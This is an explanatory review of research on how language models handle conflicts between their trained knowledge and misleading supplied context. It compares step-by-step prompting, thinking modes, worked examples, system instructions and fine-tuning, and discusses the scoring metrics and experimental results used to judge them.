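# Step-by-step prompting and in-context examples as remedies for misleading context in language models

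## The two errors a remedy has to correct

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. When someone asks it a question, its answer can come from two sources. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can use without any supplied text. Context is everything in the prompt that the model can use, such as retrieved passages, claims by the user and worked examples. Usually the two sources agree, or only one of them is relevant to the question. In a knowledge conflict, the context supports one answer and parametric knowledge supports another. Researchers have tried several ways to make models handle these conflicts better. Two of the easiest, asking for step-by-step reasoning and adding worked examples, change only the prompt.

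*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the narrower term "context-memory conflict", which distinguishes these cases from contradictions between two passages in the same prompt and from contradictions within the model's parametric knowledge. The latter show up when a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question.

### London or Paris

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) gives a simple example. The prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is London", followed by the question "What's the capital of France?" The context supports London, but the model's parametric knowledge supports Paris.

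Either answer can be the one the user wants. A teacher who pastes in a pupil's essay and asks what the pupil wrote needs London, while a traveller needs Paris. Minder and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a user gives the model a newspaper opinion article and asks for its main argument. The model should then rely heavily on the article. If the user next asks for criticisms of the argument in the same article, the model should rely more on its prior knowledge, because an opinion piece can contain misleading claims that are stated very confidently.

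A model should not always favor the context or always favor its training, because prompts can carry misinformation and parametric knowledge goes out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) lists the question of when context should override parametric knowledge among the field's research gaps. Some questions need both sources at once. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) asks which country the Eiffel Tower would stand in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France while still using the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

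### Ignoring good evidence and accepting misleading context

A model can ignore context it should use, or accept context it should reject. Yamin and colleagues call these errors context-ignoring and context-overfitting. The corresponding successes are context-following, which means giving the answer the context supports when it conflicts with parametric knowledge, and resistance, which means keeping a correct answer when the context supports a wrong one.

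One model can make both errors. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each from T5 XXL, an older Google model. The researchers asked which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and supplied a passage edited to put them in The Rolling Stones. The model answered "Pink Floyd". They also asked how British art has survived in Normandy, and supplied a passage about how *Norman* art has survived in *Britain*. The model took its answer, stonework and metalwork, from the passage, even though the passage did not address the question.

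The Pink Floyd answer is true, but it counts as an error in that experiment because Li and colleagues wanted the model to follow the passage, as it should when a developer supplies a correction to something the model learned. Experimenters often use false passages to test whether a model follows its context, since a false passage reliably contradicts what the model learned. The same output can therefore count as a failure in one experiment and a success in another, so readers need to know which answer the experimenters wanted before they can interpret a score.

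### False, irrelevant and out-of-scope context

Misleading context can be false, or it can be true but outside the scope of the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of test questions built around this distinction. One asks for the basic minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997, which was 4.25 dollars an hour. False context gives the wage on that date as 5.15 dollars. Out-of-scope context gives the wage on January 1, 1998 as 5.15 dollars, which is true but is for a different year. Both support the same wrong answer. Out-of-scope context can also be about the wrong place or entity. Ohio has an Adams Township in Clinton County and another in Coshocton County, so context might correctly give the population of one when the question asks about the other.

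Irrelevant context does not support any answer to the question, but it may still distract a model. For example, a premise that New York is in Canada has no bearing on where the Eiffel Tower is. Li and colleagues distinguish easy cases, where the passage is usually about another topic, from hard ones, where it shares the question's topic and perhaps its entities but does not entail an answer. Their definition of "irrelevant" also includes out-of-scope passages, which matters when comparing their results with later work.

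The distinction affects what a remedy can achieve. A model can detect out-of-scope context by comparing the date in the passage with the date in the question, which requires no knowledge of the Nebraska wage. With a single false passage, the prompt may contain no such clue, so the model has to check the claim against its parametric knowledge and favor that knowledge over the passage.

### Four remedies

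**Zero-shot chain-of-thought** means asking a model to reason step by step before answering, without showing it examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The researchers put the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin, let the model write out its reasoning, and then sent the question and the reasoning back with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". For the simple case above, the prompt would read: *The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France? Let's think step by step.* This wording doesn't tell the model whether to trust the passage or its own knowledge. The model might note that the passage names London and stop there, or it might go on to recall that the capital is Paris. The paper was aimed at other problems, and its gains in arithmetic are a poor guide to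 how the method affects knowledge conflicts. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the accuracy of an OpenAI model rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent, but on CommonsenseQA, where questions often depend on prior knowledge, it fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

A **thinking mode** is long reasoning that a model has learned, through further training, to produce before its answer. People often call both this and step-by-step prompting "reasoning", but they are different. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that the user can switch off. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers took a model that already produced such reasoning and trained it to answer directly as well, using a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when the user switches the mode off, the software places an empty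 reasoning block before the answer, and the model responds directly after it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reasoning trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) as longer and more exploratory, with self-correction and backtracking, and prompted reasoning as brittle and sensitive to wording. An experiment on prompted reasoning is therefore weak evidence about a thinking mode, and vice versa.

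Reasoning also adds a second meaning of "faithfulness". An answer is faithful to the evidence if it follows the supplied text, while stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Below, the word is used only in the first sense.

**Demonstrations** are worked examples, each with an input and an answer, placed in the prompt before the real question. Few-shot prompting uses several. Minder and colleagues show the model a passage that describes Bamako as the capital of Lima, with an instruction to consider only the context, and give the answer "Lima". They then repeat the passage with an instruction to ignore the context, and give the answer "Mali". The "Lima" example is a counterfactual demonstration, meaning one whose passage contradicts known fact and whose answer follows the passage. A prompt containing only counterfactual demonstrations would never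 show the model how to resist a misleading passage. Demonstrations are also part of the context, so a bad set can itself mislead the model.

A **system instruction** is a standing direction, usually from the developer, on how the model should use its context. Minder and colleagues use a short one, "Ignore the context in answering the query." Wang and colleagues use a longer one, which restricts the model to evidence about the exact entity, time, population and conditions in the question, and provides for abstention (choosing "insufficient information") when that evidence is missing or contradictory. It also contains the sentence "Do not use outside knowledge to correct claims in the supplied evidence." A model that followed this instruction perfectly would reject the 1998 Nebraska wage and accept the false 1997 one. Wang and colleagues put the instruction in the same message as the question,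 as experimenters often do, but a deployed product would normally put it in a separate system message that applies to the whole conversation.

**Fine-tuning** is further training that changes the model's weights, so the effect persists without special wording in the prompt. What the model learns depends on the target answers. Li and colleagues trained models on four kinds of example. When the passage entailed the right answer, the target was that answer with the note "from context". When they had edited the passage to support a different answer, the target was the edited answer with the same note. When the passage was irrelevant or missing, the target was whatever the model had answered before training, right or wrong, with a note that the context was irrelevant or empty. This teaches models to follow relevant context and disregard irrelevant text, but not to resist false passages, because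 the edited examples reward accepting them. *CUB* (2025) describes a similar mixture, with irrelevant passages attached only to questions the model had already answered correctly. Minder and colleagues instead train on each question twice, with opposite instructions and opposite target answers.

### Three ways of keeping score

The **lure rate**, which comes from MisleadQA, measures how often misleading context spoils an answer that the model would otherwise get right. The "lure" is the wrong answer that the context supports. For a model $m$ and a type of misleading context $t$,

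$$\text{LR}_{m,t} = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{o}_{m,i}(t) = \ell_i\right]$$

where $B_m$ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without context, $\hat{o}_{m,i}(t)$ is its choice on question $i$ once the context is present, and $\ell_i$ is the lure. The bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If a model gets 400 questions right unaided and misleading context moves it to the lure on 100 of them, the lure rate is 25 percent. Restricting the count to $B_m$ leaves out most questions on which the model was ignorant to begin with (a lucky guess can still get in). The rate is silent, however, about the other 300 questions. A model that abstained on every one of the 400 would have a perfect lure rate of zero, and for this reason Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining answers together.

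The **Reality Rate** applies when the misleading context is a false rule taught by demonstrations. It comes from FakeContext-Bench, a test set by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*. In one item the user announces a personal law of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three worked examples that fit it. The prompt then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons and physics gives 8. With $N_R$ the number of factually correct answers and $N_C$ the number that follow the false rule,

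$$\text{Reality Rate} = \frac{N_R}{N_R + N_C}$$

The Reality Rate excludes answers that are neither correct nor consistent with the rule in the context. If a model gives thirty correct answers, fifty that follow the rule and twenty of some other kind, its Reality Rate is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. Excluding the twenty keeps plain arithmetic slips from counting as context-following, but it also lets a model have a high Reality Rate while getting few questions right.

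Both measures run in one direction. The context is always the wrong thing to follow, so a model that disregarded all context, good and bad, would look excellent on either. **Pair accuracy**, from the controllable context sensitivity task of Minder and colleagues, closes that loophole. The researchers put each question $q$ and its conflicting context $c$ to the model twice, once with an instruction to use the context and once with an instruction to ignore it. The pair counts only if both answers are right:

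$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,c) \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{a}_{\text{use}} = a_{\text{context}}\right] \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{a}_{\text{ignore}} = a_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of pairs, $\hat{a}$ is the model's answer under each instruction, and $a_{\text{context}}$ and $a_{\text{prior}}$ are the answers that the context and parametric knowledge support (London and Paris). A model that always or never follows the context scores zero. Because the instruction specifies which source to use, pair accuracy tests whether a model can switch sources on request, but not whether it would choose well without that instruction.

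Suppose a model faces 100 such pairs and is right on 95 when told to follow the context and on 40 when told to ignore it. It is right both ways on at most 40 pairs, and on at least 35, because the 5 pairs it misses under the first instruction could all be among those 40. Pair accuracy is therefore between 35 and 40 percent. A remedy that made context-following perfect and changed nothing else would bring pair accuracy to 40 percent, a gain of at most five percentage points.

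Improving the weaker score raises pair accuracy far more than improving the stronger one, provided the stronger one doesn't fall. Raising the 40 to 80 while keeping the 95 would put pair accuracy between 75 and 80 percent. But a remedy might instead push the model toward parametric knowledge in all cases, so that it gets 95 percent right when it should ignore the context and only 40 percent when it should follow it. Measuring only the first of those scores would show a gain of 55 points, even though pair accuracy would still be between 35 and 40 percent.

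## Experiments that vary the conflict and apply no remedy

Even with no remedy applied, the same model can follow a contradicting passage almost every time in one experiment and rarely in another. Much depends on how the experimenter writes the passage, how many passages there are, and what the instructions ask for. These choices set the baseline for any remedy. If a model already follows 97 percent of false passages, a remedy could make it much more resistant to them but could hardly make it follow context more often.

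### Swapped names and fluent passages

Much of the disagreement began with two studies. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that a model had read correctly and replaced the name that answered the question with another. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write whole passages contradicting a model's own answer. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions its royal palace and museums. Models mostly followed these passages.

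Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, puts the contrast at 47 percent of answers staying with parametric knowledge after name swaps, against 96 percent context-following with fluent passages. The 47 looks like a mislabelled number. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, list the result from Longpre and colleagues as 17 percent original answers and 47 percent substitutes, so 47 percent would be the share that *followed* the passage. The three earlier teams summarise such results in one figure. If a share $K$ of the responses keep the original answer and a share $S$ switch to the substitute, then

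$$\text{Memorization ratio} = \frac{K}{K + S}$$

For the result from Longpre and colleagues, the ratio is 17/(17 + 47), or 27 percent. Like the Reality Rate, it excludes other answers, which made up the remaining 36 percent. After the swap, the model gave a third answer about twice as often as the original one.

The 96 percent figure is correct, but it applies only to ChatGPT. The model had a memorization ratio of 3.7 percent when given two fluent passages that contradicted its own answer. Across the eight models that Xie and colleagues tested on the same type of question, the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 percent.

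A real gap therefore remains, but the two studies used very different models. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned older models to answer questions from passages, while Xie and colleagues mostly prompted chat models. Xie and colleagues also tested name swaps on their own models, which kept their original answers much more often than they did with fluent passages. This comparison is better evidence that the writing matters. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to clues that a swap leaves behind. For example, a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument still points to Washington.

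### Several passages at once

ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept their own answers more often when a passage supporting those answers was added alongside the opposing one. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT's memorization ratio rose to 43.0 percent and GPT-4's rose from 8.9 to 65.4 percent. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the term fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which still chose the opposing answer more often than its own. With two passages on each side, both models favored their own answer, with ratios of 63.3 percent for ChatGPT and 75.4 percent for GPT-4.

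The order and length of the passages also affected the models' answers. PaLM 2, a Google model, kept its own answer 38.6 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2 percent when it came second. When the researchers cut the opposing passage down to a bare statement of its answer, the share of ChatGPT's responses that adopted that answer fell from 56.7 to 18.8 percent. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

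Chen and colleagues tested a system that reads up to 100 retrieved passages, and swapped the name in every passage that contained it. The memorization ratio was 3.6 percent on one set of questions. Their figures suggest that the low ratio came from training, although Jeripity Venkata attributes it to the volume of evidence. The version trained on 100 passages had a ratio of 1.5 percent when tested on one passage, while a version trained and tested on one passage had a ratio of 14.1 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that a model learns to rely on passages if they nearly always contain the answer during training.

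### A framework to reconcile the results, and its test

Jeripity Venkata proposes that earlier studies mixed up three situations. If a model sees only one contradicting document, the document's quality should matter most. If another passage supports the model's own answer, or the model has already given that answer, the outcome should depend on how well the model knows the fact. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction should matter most. The framework is meant to explain four apparent contradictions: name swaps versus fluent passages, one passage versus several, the low memorization with 100 passages, and the finding that the right behavior depends on the task.

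In the test, five models answered 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each contradiction was a single plain sentence. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, the prompt also included an instruction to use either only the document or the model's own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the contradicting sentence. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds by Wikipedia page views.

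| Model | Sentence alone | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

The prediction about the task held best. All five models followed the document 100 percent of the time when told to use only the document. The opposite instruction lowered that figure in every model, though DeepSeek still followed the document more than half the time. The prediction about well-known facts held clearly for four models and only weakly for Gemini. Fame should have made no difference when the sentence stood alone, but Llama followed the context 94.7 percent of the time on obscure facts and 72.0 percent on famous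 ones. Some of Llama's refusals are understandable because the random substitutions could be implausible, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

The test never varied the quality of the document, so the explanation for the gap between name swaps and fluent passages still rests on the work of Xie and colleagues. The models also answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without any context, so many of the "conflicts" set the sentence against a wrong answer or a guess. The main analysis does not adjust for this. Part of the difference between obscure and famous facts may arise because the models knew fewer of the obscure ones.

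### Plausible and implausible contradictions

The most striking result in Jeripity Venkata's list, a fall from 89.2 to 33.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on questions it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, comes from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). They asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then paired each question with passages that supported or contradicted the model's answer. For example, if a model answers that a boulder caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage attributing them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is an implausible one.

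When instructed to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2 percent of the time if the passage supported that answer, 71.8 percent if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent if the passage contradicted it plausibly. Conflict alone therefore explains only a minor part of the fall from 89.2 to 33.7 percent.

The 89.2 percent is a score with a helpful passage, not a score without context. The answer counted as wrong is often not false, because Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers, and scored the model's own earlier answer as the right one. The result shows that plausible text easily gets GPT-5.2 to change its answer despite instructions, but not that the model ended up with falsehoods two times in three. The model also had to write an explanation before it chose an option,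 so its score fell despite some prompted reasoning. Without a run that skipped the explanation, nobody can tell whether writing one helped.

When GPT-5.2 instead had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's own answer than when it supported that answer. All six models in the study did worse under conflict, both on tasks where they should follow the passage and on tasks where they should not, but conflict had little effect on copying out a sentence. Adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's answer helped on the first kind of task and hurt on the second. A remedy that makes models attend more closely to their context could easily do the same.

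These results differ sharply from the table above. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed a one-sentence contradiction only 6.1 percent of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 abandoned its answer in about two thirds of cases when given a plausible passage. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt also warned that the document might contain errors. It is still a good reason not to assume that an instruction that works against one sentence will work against a persuasive page.

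### How much a one-line test depends on its wording

*Memory vs. Context?* shows that results can be unstable even within the one-line format. The researchers gave 31 open models 47,299 prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the real one. They also tested five other kinds of fact, including who wrote a book and who founded a company.

Larger models tended to rely more on parametric knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and the share of memorized answers on capitals. On some other topics, the small models lacked the knowledge in the first place. The smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name the author of any book in the set. Memorized answers about well-known countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Post-training, the further training that turns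 a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, a family from the French company Mistral.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital in the standard question-and-answer format, but it did so 95 percent of the time when the question was replaced with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". Repeating the false statement once made every Pythia model follow the context between 85 and 97 percent of the time.

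This complicates tests of prompting remedies, because adding "Let's think step by step" also changes the wording. If a test uses only one template, a twenty-point gain could come from the reasoning or from the new phrasing. The extreme swings may not carry over to deployed chatbots, though. The researchers gave the models raw text without the usual chat formatting and let them generate only ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too few for reasoning.

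With all six kinds of fact combined, replacing the one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised context-following in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points and a maximum of 57. Irrelevant text had a far less predictable effect. A paragraph on plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised context-following from 29 to 93 percent in one Pythia model and lowered it by 38.8 points in one version of Ministral-3. The fluent passage's consistent effect therefore seems to come from its content rather than its length. A remedy that works against the one-line statement still needs testing against the longer passage.

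Augenstein reports that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models reject their context, and that outright knowledge conflicts are rare in the evidence that real searches retrieve. Her group also found that models more readily give up facts that never change than facts that change often, which is the reverse of what a user would want from a model that reads the news.

### Questions that need several facts

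In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used questions that require a model to combine several facts, whereas a London-or-Paris conflict involves only one. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They also made ten fictitious versions of each document, with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, the numbers of injured and dead in an accident still added up to the total casualties.

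The comparison with fully fictitious documents measures how much familiarity helps. These documents don't create a knowledge conflict in the strict sense, because a model has no stored facts about invented people. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points, in the small model OLMo-3 7B Instruct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent over all questions.

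When a model got one of these reasoning questions wrong in a fictitious version, it gave the real-world answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of cases. A remedy that only stopped models from replacing the document's answer with a memorized one would therefore leave nearly all these errors in place. The memorization ratio would also exclude nearly all of them, because it counts only answers that match the document or the memorized fact. Memorized facts may still have interfered at an intermediate step, which the final answer would not show.

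Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the entities, which creates conflicts because a familiar person may now have an invented birthplace. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities approached half, then partly recovered as the documents became fully fictitious.

Reasoning raised accuracy without making the models less dependent on familiar material. OLMo-3 7B Think, which writes out long reasoning, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real documents and by 12.6 points on their fictitious counterparts. The two models were trained separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, allows a cleaner test because the user can set its reasoning effort. Its accuracy on fictitious documents was 87.7 percent at low effort, 89.9 at medium and 88.3 at high. At every setting, it scored 3.1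 to 4.4 points higher on the real documents.

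## Experiments that switch step-by-step reasoning on and off

To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers need to give the same model the same prompts with and without it. Some of the experiments below do this by turning a thinking mode on and off. Others compare two prompts, or two models that differ in more than their reasoning. The experiments also test different abilities, such as noticing a conflict, keeping a correct answer or following a passage, and a gain in one may not bring a gain in another.

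### Prompted reasoning before thinking modes

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind MisleadQA, ran an early comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They had the model write about 50 words on each of some 9,000 topics, then made a conflicting copy of each passage by swapping in another name, date or topic. In the detection task, the model saw one of the two versions and had to say whether it conflicted with what it knew. In the location task, it also saw a question about one part of the passage and had to say whether there was a conflict on that point.

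The few-shot prompt contained four demonstrations with yes-or-no answers, and the chain-of-thought prompt contained four with the reasoning written out. For detection, this reasoning split the passage into individual facts and counted the inconsistencies. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of demonstration and does not test zero-shot chain-of-thought.

The researchers scored both prompts by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of reported conflicts that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of real conflicts that the model reports):

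$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Chain-of-thought prompting raised F1 on conflict detection from 0.520 to 0.779. Precision was almost perfect with either prompt, so the gain came from recall, which rose from 35.1 to 63.9 percent. The score of 0.779 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.667 if half the passages contain a conflict.

The two prompts scored about the same on location, 0.541 for few-shot and 0.519 for chain-of-thought, but led to opposite errors. With the few-shot prompt, the model caught 86.0 percent of the conflicts, but only 39.5 percent of its reports were correct. With chain-of-thought, it caught 37.5 percent, and 84.3 percent of its reports were correct. The similarity in scores also depended on the wording. When the model was asked whether the information was *consistent* with what it knew, few-shot fell to 0.143 while chain-of-thought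 scored 0.671. Across four wordings, the chain-of-thought scores varied much less than the few-shot scores.

Scores usually levelled off with as few as two demonstrations. Chain-of-thought prompting improved more with extra demonstrations, especially on location, but it too levelled off at about eight.

In one failure, an altered passage gave "trade balance" the definition of Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The model's prompted reasoning began "Based on my knowledge", repeated the passage's definition and counted no inconsistencies. The model recalled that a trade balance is the difference between exports and imports in only one of five further attempts, and in that attempt it reported the conflict. The reasoning helped only when the model recalled the correct definition, and the passage offered an easy alternative to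 copy.

In a third task, the model had to give both the passage's answer and its own. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the share of cases in which GPT-3.5 Turbo got both right from 28.5 to 47.3 percent. GPT-4 got both right in 60.4 percent of cases with few-shot prompting and 62.5 percent with chain-of-thought. Written-out reasoning barely helped the stronger model, which is a reason not to expect the large gains of 2023 from current models.

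### Thinking modes and resistance to persuasion

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a thinking mode improves resistance. In its experiments, one model argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that another model had answered correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a test set covering many academic subjects. The persuasion rate, much like the lure rate, is the share of cases in which the model that had answered correctly switched to the wrong answer the other model argued for.

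The researchers could switch thinking mode on or off in three of the models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, a small model from Tencent. Switching it on in the model being persuaded lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when that model saw only the persuader's finished argument, and by 10.4 points when it also saw the persuader's reasoning. Visible reasoning made the persuaders about 21 points more effective, so there was more room for improvement in that setting.

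Zhao and colleagues also tried the prompt "Let's think step by step" on models without a thinking mode. It lowered the persuasion rate, but by less than turning on thinking mode did in other models. This is some evidence that trained thinking protects better than prompted reasoning, although differences between the models may account for part of the gap.

Step-by-step reasoning can protect the model that writes it but mislead another model that reads it. In one test, the persuasion rate was 46.3 percent without visible reasoning and 65.8 percent with it. Replacing the reasoning with random tokens of the same length still gave 61.6 percent, and repeating the conclusion gave 70.9 percent. Much of the effect therefore came from length and repetition. When models pass messages to each other, one model's reasoning becomes part of another's context, where it can make a wrong answer more persuasive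 without adding any evidence.

The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D. When the researchers reversed the positions, the pattern across models held but the rates changed, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. The factual questions also didn't test whether a model would accept a good argument, so a model that resisted every argument, good or bad, would have scored just as well.

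*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in a setting closer to a search product. Its system turns Wikipedia sentences and the sources they cite into questions, then tests whether models can answer them from retrieved documents. It gives some questions a false premise by changing a surname or a date. Reasoning models were more reliable when the retrieved text was wrong, when the question had a false premise and when the documents conflicted with what the models had learned in training. Because the finding concerns reasoning models as a class, it is weaker evidence about reasoning itself than an experiment that turns reasoning on and off within one model.

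### Impossible statistics in a group conversation

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found no such benefit when the misleading detail was a number that the model had to check. In one scenario, an investment team discusses what share of customers a company retains. Three sources put it at about 82 percent. An analyst says 49 percent, describes a sensible method applied to 2,400 accounts, and gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03 percent. That interval is too narrow for 2,400 accounts and should run from roughly 47 to 51 percent.

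The model has to produce a single estimate. The researchers measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources. An estimate of 82 percent gives an index of 0, and an estimate of 49 percent gives 1. An estimate of 52 percent gives (52 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.91, which means the estimate is much closer to the analyst's figure than to the average of the other sources.

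When the researchers showed models the retention claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. But in the group conversation, an impossible interval had almost as much influence as a valid one.

Pradhan and Goley compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Thinking made none of them better at discounting the impossible numbers. Pradhan and Goley say the index for impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of the index for valid ones in every model and both modes, but elsewhere they report 0.64 and 0.72 for Sonnet 4.5, a gap of 0.08. Even with the larger gap, the model gave the impossible statistics most of the weight it gave the valid ones.

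Thinking did affect how models judged the analyst's method. In three of the four, it increased the extra weight they gave the analyst for describing a sound method with valid statistics instead of making a bare claim. In Qwen3-32B, that extra weight rose from 0.11 to 0.24. OLMo 3, an open model, showed a similar split during training. Its ability to discount nonsensical methods rose from 0.44 to 0.61 on the index between the first stage of post-training and the last round of reinforcement learning, while its ability to discount impossible numbers rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

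Models often failed to correct for problems they noticed in their written reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29.4 percent of the retention trials, but still endorsed the analyst in 48 percent of those trials. In one case, it called the interval suspicious and then settled on an estimate of 52 to 55 percent. Models tested on MisleadQA also sometimes recognised a scope mismatch and still gave the wrong answer.

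This problem differs from the London or Paris example because the models had no stored retention figure for the company and needed general knowledge of statistics to identify the faulty evidence. The result is good evidence that a thinking mode does not reliably make a model check numbers it wasn't asked to check, but weaker evidence about cases where the model has already learned the answer.

### False definitions in school questions

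*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B on 6,828 school questions, with thinking on and off. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote helpful, irrelevant and misleading notes of about 35 tokens each. One question asks which figure of speech is in the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant anymore because it's too crowded. The answer is paradox, but a misleading note defines a paradox as an exaggeration used for emphasis.

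The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Gemini wrote two notes of each kind, and where only one is used, it is the first.

| Added text | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | Hunyuan-7B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| One helpful note | 90.3 | 97.1 | 81.6 | 89.3 |
| One irrelevant note | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
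| One misleading note | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two misleading notes | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| One helpful and one misleading note | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

The researchers conclude that thinking increases the damage from misinformation. A misleading note lowered Qwen's accuracy by 16.4 points with thinking on and 10.2 with it off. Hunyuan's accuracy fell by 11.9 points with thinking on and 0.4 with it off. Yet both models were still usually more accurate with thinking on. When all the notes were misleading, the only exception was Hunyuan with two notes. Final accuracy matters more than the size of the drop when deciding whether to turn thinking on.

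The falls are also hard to compare because the two modes start with different sets of correct answers. Without any notes, Qwen got 10.9 percent of the questions right with thinking on but not with it off, so it could not lose those answers with thinking off. If the misleading note spoiled all of them, they would account for 10.9 of the 16.4 points lost with thinking on. The remaining 5.5 points would be a smaller loss than the 10.2 points lost with thinking off. The published figures don't show which answers changed. A lure rate calculated on questions that both modes get right without notes would show whether thinking makes the model easier to mislead.

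Adding a helpful note alongside the misleading one reversed most of the drop. With thinking on, Qwen recovered from 79.9 to 93.0 percent. The prompt now contained a true statement that Qwen could compare with the false one, so it did not have to rely on its parametric knowledge alone.

These results seem to conflict with those of *Reasoning or Rambling?*, which also tested Hunyuan-7B. The different kinds of misleading text may explain part of the conflict. A persuader argues openly for a wrong option, whereas a false definition is a premise the model has to apply itself. Careful reasoning from a false premise can lead to the wrong answer more reliably than a quick reply that barely uses the premise. This is an inference, since neither study tested both kinds of text on the same questions.

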